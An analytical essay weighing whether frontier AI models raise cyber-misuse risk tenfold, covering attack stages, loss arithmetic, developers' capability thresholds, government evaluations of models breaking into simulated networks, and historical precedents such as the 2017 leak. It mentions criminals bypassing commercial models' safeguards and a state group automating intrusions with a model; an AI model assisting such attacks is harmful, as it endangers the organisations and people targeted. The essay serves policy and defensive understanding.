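# Do frontier AI models raise the risk of cyber misuse tenfold?

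## What cyber risk consists of and what a tenfold rise would mean

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, spy on, damage or hold to ransom someone else's computers. Cyber misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI model to prepare or carry out such an attack. It became a public controversy in 2026, when developers began to describe their newest frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) as unusually good at breaking into software. In April the American company Anthropic thought its Claude Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In August *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic's competitor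 OpenAI, said that more capable models can strengthen defences but also enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". Sceptics answered that Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch.

Much of this argument is about the size of the increase, but "ten times the risk" might mean ten times as many attacks, attacks that cost a tenth as much, or ten times the damage in a year. These measures can change by very different amounts. "Step change" is also ambiguous. Some people use it for a rise well above the earlier trend, and others use it for something that nobody could do before.

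### How an attack works

Most attacks on an organisation go through the same few stages. The attacker first gets in, for example by tricking an employee into handing over a password or by using a flaw in a program that faces the internet. The first machine rarely holds anything of value, so the attacker then spreads through the network, collecting more passwords and permissions. The attacker then pursues the goal of the attack, which may be to copy files, lock them, or shut something down. Criminals must also make money from the attack by negotiating a ransom or selling the data, and then launder the proceeds. Spies can skip this last stage, but someone still has to read the stolen files.

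A failure at any stage can end the attack. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker who reaches a stage always has an even chance of getting through it. The whole attack then works one time in sixteen. A tool that guaranteed success at the first stage would only double that, to one in eight.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on and responds to attacks, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, eleven months before Mythos Preview. The NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI in parts of this sequence, to research victims, look for flaws, deceive people, write basic malicious software and sort through stolen data. It expected the volume and impact of intrusions to grow up to 2027, mostly because familiar techniques would improve and less because new ones would appear.

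People debating cyber risk often confuse two technical skills, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or in the way someone has set it up. An exploit is a working means of using that weakness, usually a piece of code. Epoch AI illustrates the difference with memory errors. Finding one means searching a program for a line that could corrupt the computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out an input that corrupts the memory in a way that crashes the program or runs the attacker's own commands. Many real flaws are of no use to an attacker because nobody manages to exploit them.

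Epoch AI adds that an attack requires both finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. This is true of attacks that use a software flaw nobody has exploited before. An attacker with a stolen password needs to do neither, and an attacker with a ready-made exploit needs only a target that is still vulnerable to it. Defenders benefit mostly from finding flaws, since they can repair a flaw without building an exploit for it, though a working exploit does prove that the flaw is real and worth fixing.

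Who knows about the flaw also matters. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, and attackers can use it only against systems whose owners have not yet updated them, though there are still a great many of these. NCSC reported that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks had already shrunk to days, and expected AI to shorten it further.

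### Who attacks

States have the money, specialists and patience to spend months on a single target. Their intelligence services and military units mostly want secrets, or access to another country's infrastructure that might be useful later. Organised criminals want money and care about the return on their effort. They buy much of what they need from one another, including access to networks that somebody else has already broken into. Amateurs range from curious novices to hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, and they mostly rely on known flaws and other people's tools. Hackers for hire, who break in on behalf of clients, don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

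A new AI model does not help all of these people equally. This help is called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with access to the model than with the tools they already had. NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, because only they had the investment, training data and expertise. It also expected skilled criminals to work on bypassing the safeguards of commercial models and sell the results as a service. That would give uplift to novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists too, but "from a low base".

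When a group of attackers causes only a small share of losses, even a tenfold increase in the damage they do has a limited effect on the total. This low base usually gets too little attention. If amateurs cause 2% of all losses from cyberattacks (an invented figure) and a new model multiplies the damage they do by ten, total losses rise by 18%. An insurer would probably notice that increase, but it is far smaller than a tenfold rise in overall risk.

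### The arithmetic of a tenfold rise

Capability is what a model can do, threat is what attackers are able and willing to do, and risk is the harm to be expected once defences have had their effect. A laboratory test in which a model builds a working exploit for a web browser is evidence of capability. Whether that capability adds to the threat depends on who has access to the model, what the developer lets them do with it and whether they want to build exploits. The effect on risk also depends on factors such as how quickly people update their browsers.

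Risk in this sense has a simple form:

Expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × average loss per success

"Expected" means the average over many possible years, weighted by how likely each is. The equation is true by definition, and it is useful mainly because it makes people who claim that risk has changed say which factor changed. The following numbers are invented.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Average loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
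|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| After | 3,000 | 3% | $500,000 | $45 million |

If attackers try three times as often, each attempt is 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and the average loss per success stays the same, the risk is 4.5 times what it was. That increase would do serious harm, but it is less than half of tenfold. For the risk to rise tenfold, the average loss would also have to rise to about 2.2 times its previous level.

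The same calculation can also be used against the sceptics. If all three factors grow together, each needs to increase only about 2.15 times (the cube root of ten) for the total to rise tenfold. Three reports could each describe a rough doubling of a different factor, none of them very alarming on its own, and together they would imply a roughly eightfold rise.

The success rate cannot exceed 100%, so where attackers already succeed 40% of the time, it can rise at most 2.5-fold. The factors also affect one another. If attempts rise tenfold and defenders respond by cutting the success rate from 2% to 0.5%, losses rise 2.5-fold. If the additional attempts go mostly to small firms with little to steal, the average loss falls. When a few rare attacks do most of the damage, a run of ordinary years is weak evidence about the expected loss.

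Cost is not a term in the equation, but it affects losses indirectly by changing how many attacks people attempt and whom they target. A tenfold fall in the cost of one stage therefore need not produce anything close to a tenfold rise in losses. Suppose an attack costs a criminal group $100,000, including $20,000 to find a way in, and a model cuts that stage to $2,000. The whole attack now costs $82,000, so a group with a fixed budget can mount about 22% more attacks, and losses rise by the same percentage if nothing else changes. In general, if a stage makes up a share *s* of the total cost, making it ten times cheaper reduces the total to 1 − 0.9*s* of the original. Even if the stage takes half the budget, the total falls only to 55%. The 20% share in this example is invented, and evidence is needed to establish how real attackers' costs divide among the stages.

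Criminals attack when they expect to take in more than they spend, so a fall in cost makes more victims worth attacking. A victim who would yield $90,000 on average is not worth attacking at a cost of $100,000 but is at $82,000. If a great many potential victims are worth slightly less than an attack used to cost, a modest fall could cause a large rise in attempts, which would support the more worried view. Otherwise, even a large fall could have little effect, because a shortage of profitable targets, or of people to negotiate and launder money, would limit the number of attacks.

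Finally, a multiple depends on its baseline. Suppose yearly losses would be $10 million without generative AI, are $40 million with existing models, and rise to $45 million after one new model is released. Risk is then 4.5 times what it would be without generative AI, and one-eighth higher than it was just before the release. Both figures are correct, so people using different baselines won't settle a disagreement by quoting them.

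### Where developers draw their lines

AI developers publish frameworks naming capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from these frameworks, so their exact wording matters.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only what the company calls severe harm: thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars. For cybersecurity OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, meaning systems that someone has set up and maintained to resist attack, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two stiffer conditions:

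- with suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every level of severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and build working exploits for them, with no human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model to the public. For a Critical model, the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard.

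In the terms of the equation, High mainly concerns the number of attempts, because the harm OpenAI associates with it is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. Critical concerns success against targets that currently withstand attack, and the larger losses that would follow. OpenAI describes this level in general as a "qualitatively new threat vector". The two levels therefore correspond fairly well to the two meanings of "step change", more of the same and something new. Neither definition contains a number. However, before OpenAI tracks a category of risk, it asks whether the outcome would be unachievable with the tools of about 2021. Such an early baseline makes it easier to find that AI has made a difference.

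The labels reflect caution as well as measurement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators in California and the European Union, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though every new model might be High, according to *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026. A High rating is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the world than it sounds. The companion document has three tiers for cyber offence. The top tier repeats the Critical wording almost exactly, and the middle tier is built around the High wording. But the document counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe, a far lower bar than the one in the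 *Preparedness Framework*.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) used a factor of ten to define "cyber uplift level 1". A model reached that level if it could significantly assist high-impact attacks, with "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". Because the reduction had to be overall, making one stage of an attack ten times cheaper would not have been enough. A separate level, "cyber autonomy", covered models that could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google DeepMind expected that defences might also improve and conceded that it was unclear how far its capability levels would translate into real-world harm, so it did not equate cheaper attacks with more harm.

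People still cite that wording, but it lasted less than eight months. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced both levels with a single one, which a model reaches when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline as a world without generative AI. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the definition and recommends somewhat tighter security around such models. The newer test is closer to what most people mean by risk because it concerns harm rather than the attacker's costs. It is also much harder to check, because a tester can try to estimate whether an attack has become ten times cheaper, but the new definition gives no figure for the additional harm. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable,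 it also considers what other public models can already do, so the same document uses both of the starting points described above.

Anthropic's counterpart to these frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no equivalent line. Offensive cyber is not among the policy's four threat models and no threshold depends on it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on one of the company's risk reports. The commentator found this odd because cyber matters drove more of the changes in the risk report than any other subject.

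OpenAI's definitions may not last either. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November OpenAI was still rating models by the old labels.

### The models in dispute

Most of the argument concerns four models.

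- Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, 7 April 2026. Anthropic made it available to the participants in Project Glasswing, its initiative for securing important software. Some published test results come from an earlier and weaker version.
- Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic, 9 June 2026. Epoch AI describes it as modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests.
- GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, bears the date 3 September 2026. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, a decision it announced two days earlier in *Path to Astra* (2026).
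- GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, 17 November 2026. OpenAI launched it together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a more economical model for everyday work, and rated both Critical, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

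## The view that frontier models change the threat in kind

A serious cyberattack has always needed skilled people, and there have never been many of them. Those who believe that frontier models change the threat in kind think this limit is disappearing. Their statements, put together, make an argument with five premises:

1. Finding and exploiting flaws used to take expertise that few people had, and attackers can now buy it. The cost, effort and expertise required "have all dropped dramatically", according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of Mythos Preview.
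2. Copies of a model can work in parallel, so the number of operations no longer depends on the number of skilled people. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a think-tank paper for American policymakers, describes a shrinking "human operator bottleneck".
3. Attackers turn flaws into attacks faster than owners can patch them. For IAPS the central danger is that "cyber defenders cannot keep pace with attackers".
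4. Old systems hold a large stock of undiscovered flaws. Anthropic reports finding some that had "survived decades of human review".
5. Small groups gain what only states had. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that such models make it "much easier for non-state actors to take down critical infrastructure".

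People who hold this view conclude that skill no longer limits how many attacks happen or who can carry them out, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

### What each holder claims

Frontier models could change the kind of threat that attackers pose without raising the risk tenfold. The risk could also rise tenfold without such a change, if attackers did what they do today ten times as often.

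Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the boldest claim, that the balance between attackers and defenders has "fundamentally changed". Hendrycks makes a narrower claim about who can attack. Attacks becoming "much easier" is a change in degree, but it becomes a change in kind if a group can now shut down a water system that it could not have shut down last year. Hendrycks reasons that operators often go years without updating such systems because they fear breaking the connections between them or setting off a chain of failures.

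In April, Anthropic wrote that AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. It was more careful about attacks, writing that without safeguards these skills could make attacks of all kinds "much more frequent and destructive", which is a large change in degree. A month later, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), called Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits a "step-change" over earlier models. The researchers expected models this capable to become widely available within six to twelve months.

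OpenAI explained its Critical rating of Astra by pointing to the first of the rating's two conditions, which concerns zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra found zero-days in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. In a separate test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it found and used two more. The condition requires this for "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's published examples cover only browser software and one operating system. The rating is also a claim about capability rather than risk, and OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

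Government warnings mostly concern speed. On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). In their advisory, the agencies said that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex (The Straits Times, *AI cybersecurity risks*, 2026). These claims describe a change in degree, except perhaps the one about barriers. The agencies also expected AI to transform cyber operations, but three months later Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that the nature of this "fundamental transformation" was still unclear.

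The open letter of 27 August is also about time. More than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, wrote that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, as CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported. Someone could sign that whether they believed AI creates a new kind of threat or only speeds up the old one.

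The British NCSC makes stronger claims about capability than about attacks. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Haigh was responding to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, in which two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of basic security standards. The NCSC added that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

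The NCSC describes a step change in what models can do, but only a change of degree in the attacks themselves. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the agency said there had been a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

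None of these people and organisations gives a number for the rise in risk, so the tenfold figure does not come from their warnings. Anthropic does give a baseline, saying that cybercrime "might" cost the world around $500 billion a year. Ten times that would be $5 trillion, or about 4% of world economic output. IAPS cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a little over thirteen months, but the assessment measures what models can do, not how much harm they cause.

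### What each premise needs to yield a factor of ten

One premise of this view is that people without hacking expertise can now buy it from a model. The most striking evidence comes from Anthropic, whose engineers "with no formal security training" asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. But they were professional engineers at the company that built the model, so they were not typical beginners. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful attack in AISI's test took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, with its safeguards switched off.

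Even if AI made expertise free, attacks would become ten times cheaper only if expertise had made up at least 90% of their cost. For the risk to rise tenfold, attackers would then have to spend the savings on ten times as many attacks, against victims who yield as much as current ones. This is more plausible for spies whose main expense is specialists to find zero-days than for a gang that buys stolen passwords.

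An attacker with unrestricted access to such a model could run many copies in parallel, and computing costs would hardly limit the number of attacks. Attacks like those in the AISI test cost $168 each, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000. The remaining human work may still limit the number. IAPS mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 to automate 80% to 90% of an operation. If that means the operators saved 80% to 90% of their time, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations.

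A tenfold increase in attacks therefore requires models to do 90% of the work, the top of the range, and the remaining 10% must include everything people still do. A criminal who spends half the week breaking into networks and the other half negotiating ransoms and laundering money could mount only about 1.8 times as many attacks if a model took over 90% of the break-in work. To mount ten times as many, the criminal would need models to take over most of the negotiating and laundering too.

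**Attacks before patches.** According to a tracking site cited by IAPS, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The averages leave out flaws that attackers never exploited. If the site groups flaws by year of disclosure, the recent averages will also be too short, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 and first exploited in 2028 is not in the data yet.

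Even taken at face value, the drop from 23 days to 20 hours affects owners very unequally. An owner is exposed from the day an exploit exists until the day they install the fix, so the effect depends on how long they take to patch. The patching times in this table are only illustrations.

| Owner installs the fix after | Days exposed if the exploit takes 23 days | Days exposed if it takes 20 hours | Increase |
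|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 2 | 24.2 | 12 times |
| 30 days | 7 | 29.2 | 4.2 times |
| 90 days | 67 | 89.2 | 1.3 times |
| 365 days | 342 | 364.2 | 1.1 times |

Exposure rises tenfold or more only for owners who patch within about 25 days, including those who used to finish patching before any exploit appeared. The slowest owners were already exposed nearly all the time, and they include much of industry. In a survey that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment patched it at least monthly. Faster exploits alone would raise the risk tenfold only if most losses came from owners who patch promptly.

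The alternative is a jump in the number of dangerous flaws that need patching at once. A progress report from May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part. IAPS thinks that even two or three times as many discoveries of catastrophic flaws (easy ones that affect millions of systems) would overwhelm the people who patch them. If so, losses could grow much faster than the number of flaws, which seems to be the best argument that risk rises by a large multiple.

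**A stock of old flaws.** Anthropic's examples include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Both are good evidence that careful people miss things for decades. But volunteers and companies still maintain both of these well-known programs and have fixed the flaws. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine, which is much less serious than taking it over.

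The premises conflict when applied to the old systems that worry Hendrycks. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a commentary on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, argues that language models do best on widely used software that resembles their training data. Mythos is probably least able to find or exploit flaws in industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. A motivated attacker who knew one of those fields well could still get a great deal out of the model, but that requires scarce expertise, which is no longer necessary according to premise 1.

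More flaws lead to more attacks only if attackers were short of flaws to exploit. The NCSC's finding that this autumn's attackers used nothing new suggests that many were not. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes British organisations' longstanding weaknesses to "tech on the cheap". New flaws matter most against targets that fix the known ones. For new flaws to raise the risk tenfold, attacks on those targets would have to succeed ten times as often, and those targets would have to account for nearly all the losses. Such an increase in success is possible only where fewer than one in ten attacks succeed now.

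**Small groups with the power of states.** The low base described earlier makes a tenfold rise hard to reach under this premise. If small groups cause a share *p* of all losses and everyone else's damage stays the same, the small groups' damage must grow by a factor of 1 + 9/*p* for the total to rise tenfold. That factor is 19 if they cause half of all losses now, 91 if they cause a tenth, and 451 if they cause 2%. A larger number of ordinary break-ins by amateurs won't produce increases this large, but a few attacks on power or water might. A tenfold rise under this premise therefore depends on rare disasters.

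A defender of the argument can answer that no single premise has to account for a tenfold increase. Parallel copies affect the number of attempts, slow patching and old flaws affect the chance of success, and new attackers affect the loss per success, and these factors multiply. This is a good answer, but it invites double counting. Cheap expertise, parallel copies and stronger small groups are largely the same change, described in terms of its cost, its scale and who benefits. Someone who assigns a doubling to each and multiplies them gets an eightfold increase, even though the evidence may support only one doubling.

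### The charge of commercial interest

Sceptics reply that the loudest warnings come from companies with something to sell. The facts behind this accusation are not in dispute. Project Glasswing's participants received free credits, after which Anthropic planned to charge them for Mythos Preview. IAPS puts the price at roughly five times that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic tells customers on a product page, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, that "defenses built on last year's assumptions are already behind". Many of the people outside these companies who give warnings also have ties to industry. Hendrycks advises the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. Goldstein sits on the advisory board of an investor in cybersecurity firms, and discloses this when quoting one of the investor's partners on how unprepared the world is.

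OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. These commercially costly decisions lend the view some support, though withholding a product as too dangerous also brings a good deal of free publicity. In April, IAPS itself complained that most evaluations, including those of Mythos, relied mainly on what developers reported.

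The better reply is that AISI, a government institute that sells no models, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI's conclusion was much more modest than Anthropic's publicity. AISI found that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

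The December test is harder to dismiss because AISI had tried to build one that models would fail. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the simulated network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models got through in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

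These tests show that the developers did not make the capability up, but they don't establish whether the developers exaggerate the danger, because AISI tested the models without the safeguards that ordinary users face and measured no real attacks. The NCSC's December warning does not independently confirm AISI's results, because the NCSC reviewed the design of AISI's simulated network and based the warning on the same runs.

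## The view that attacks have always grown with their tools

Many security practitioners see frontier models as the latest in a long series of tools that have made attacks easier. Attackers have automated parts of their work since at least the 1990s, and each generation of tools let less skilled people do what once took an expert. Attacks multiplied and defenders adapted, but the basic methods stayed much the same. Most attackers still get in by exploiting flaws that already have a fix, using stolen passwords or deceiving someone, so they don't need a model that is very good at finding new flaws. If so, the old defenses should still work, above all installing updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

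The history supports a good deal of this, but it also includes at least one tenfold rise.

### Earlier tools and what followed them

In April 1995 the security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for known weaknesses. Newspapers compared the release to handing out weapons, because anyone could now look for weaknesses that only specialists had known how to find. The wave of break-ins that people feared did not come. In late 1996 Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites and judged that an intruder could break into or disable more than 60% of them, so there were evidently far more weaknesses than people trying to exploit them.

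Scanners find weaknesses but do not exploit them. In 2003 H. D. Moore began publishing Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, which let people who could not write an exploit run someone else's. Security staff use it to test their own systems, and attackers use it too. It is hard to say how many attacks it made possible, since attackers could often have found the same exploits elsewhere. But for more than twenty years, attackers have been able to exploit known flaws without knowing how to write an exploit.

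Automated flaw-finding is older still. Fuzzing feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input to see whether it crashes. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that fuzzing crashed or hung at least a quarter of the standard utility programs on every version of Unix they tested. Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source software, OSS-Fuzz, since December 2016, and by August 2023 it had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers can fuzz the same programs, yet no surge in attacks followed. Flaw-finding has since become faster. Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing reported finding a similar number of serious flaws in under two months, compared with nearly seven years for OSS-Fuzz, though the OSS-Fuzz total counts flaws that developers had fixed.

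Criminals turned automation into a business. From 2010 they could rent Blackhole, an exploit kit that attacked the browsers of people who visited a booby-trapped website. A year's licence cost about $1,500, and most of the flaws it used already had fixes. Russian police arrested its author in 2013 and other kits took its place, but the trade in exploit kits shrank after 2016. By then browsers were updating themselves and dropping the add-ons, such as Java and Flash, that the kits relied on.

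Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, followed the same pattern. From the mid-2010s, developers increasingly leased it to affiliates, who carried out the break-ins and shared the ransom. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated total ransoms at $220 million in 2019 and $1.1 billion in 2023, a fivefold rise in four years. Leasing does not explain all of the rise, since gangs also moved on to richer victims and began threatening to publish stolen files. In May 2021, criminals using leased ransomware got into Colonial Pipeline with a stolen password to an old account, and the company shut the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. Nearly five years before Mythos Preview, this group had already taken down critical infrastructure, which Hendrycks fears AI will let small groups do.

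### The leak of 2017

On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, including working exploits for Windows. Unlike the tools above, these put the best capabilities of a state into everyone's hands at once. The leak is the nearest precedent for the sudden release of a model with elite skills. Microsoft had issued a fix for the most important flaws on 14 March.

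On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, ransomware that used a leaked exploit to spread by itself. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the health department later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows and could have protected themselves by following basic security practice.

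NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and could use them to reach computers whose owners had installed the fix, so patching was a weaker defence against it than against WannaCry.

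High estimates for the two attacks add up to about $14 billion. The think tank CSIS and the security firm McAfee estimated that cybercrime cost the world close to $600 billion a year at the time. By these rough estimates, the sudden release of elite tools added a little over 2% to a year's losses. The release also helped amateurs less than one might expect. The two worst attacks came from states that already had skilled hackers, and criminals with the same tools did nothing comparable.

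It is harder to establish how far the harm fell once owners patched. WannaCry's first wave slowed within hours because a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found and triggered its kill switch, not because of patching. No later outbreak based on the leaked tools did nearly as much damage as NotPetya. But attackers could still exploit the flaws wherever owners had not installed the fix. In August 2018, 17 months after Microsoft issued the fix, a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

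The leak is an imperfect guide to what a model might do because it contained a fixed set of exploits, and a machine that received the fix was safe from them for good. Someone with a capable model can look for another flaw when owners fix the last one, so the harm may not fade as it did after 2017. But defenders can also use a model to find flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks, which the leak did not help them do.

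### How intruders get in now

The claim that most intruders use known flaws and stolen passwords is still roughly right, but less so than a few years ago. It usually comes from Verizon's annual breach report. The latest edition, described in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. For the first time in the report's 19 years, exploiting software flaws was the most common way in. It accounted for 31% of breaches, up from 20%, while the share that began with stolen passwords and other credentials fell from 22% to 13%, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

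Part of the fall in stolen credentials comes from a change in Verizon's categories. The 13% also counts only breaches that began with stolen credentials. Passwork, which sells a password manager, notes that credential abuse appears somewhere in 39% of the breaches. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) states that weaknesses in logins and permissions mattered in almost 90% of the company's investigations. The company sells protection against those weaknesses, and its figure isn't limited to breaches that began with them. Still, an attacker with a new exploit usually needs working logins to get much further.

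Attackers also exploit new flaws. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a review of the breaches that Google's incident-response firm investigated in 2025, lists exploits as the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32%. The flaws that intruders exploited most often were zero-days in business software. At least four groups probably used one of these, in a product of the German company SAP, before a fix existed, and six more used it afterwards. Better discovery would help both sets of groups, because the first four needed somebody to find the flaw, and the other six could then use it against victims who were slow to update.

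Even so, if 31% of breaches start with a software flaw and the rest stay constant, better exploits alone would have to make those breaches 30 times as common to raise the total tenfold. Losses could grow faster than the number of breaches, since a few that start with a software flaw could be far more costly than the rest.

Sceptics put more weight on the finding that owners leave known flaws open. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes this to the number of flaws, and TechTarget reports that the median organisation had 16 from the list to fix, up from 11. Multiplying the median number of flaws by the share not fully fixed gives a rough backlog of about seven flaws per organisation in the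 first year and twelve in the second.

This counts against the idea that better discovery changes little. If owners can't fix all the flaws that are found, more discoveries will add to the old weaknesses that most attackers use. Frontier models did not cause this increase, because the data predate Mythos Preview, but they could cause a later one.

The claim that basic security works has better support. The NCSC has reported that organisations holding its basic-security certificate, Cyber Essentials, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek the certificate, so the measures it requires cannot account for the whole reduction. But even if they account for only half of it, few other precautions would do as much.

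### The doubters of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several network defenders made this argument. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, said his industry had "never had a problem finding vulnerabilities" and already had a backlog of unfixed ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reports that Lindner pointed to Anthropic's own admission that over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found remained unpatched. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction of its findings by then, so most of the software's makers could not yet have fixed them. Lindner also said that Mythos would do little about impersonation, in which an attacker poses as a boss or an IT worker.

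A month later, in Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought that nobody yet knew enough about how the capability would carry over to real-world use to justify the official response. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official now at the anti-ransomware firm Halcyon, said that adversaries had "gotten really good without AI" and that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour. Kaiser added that most threats did not use AI.

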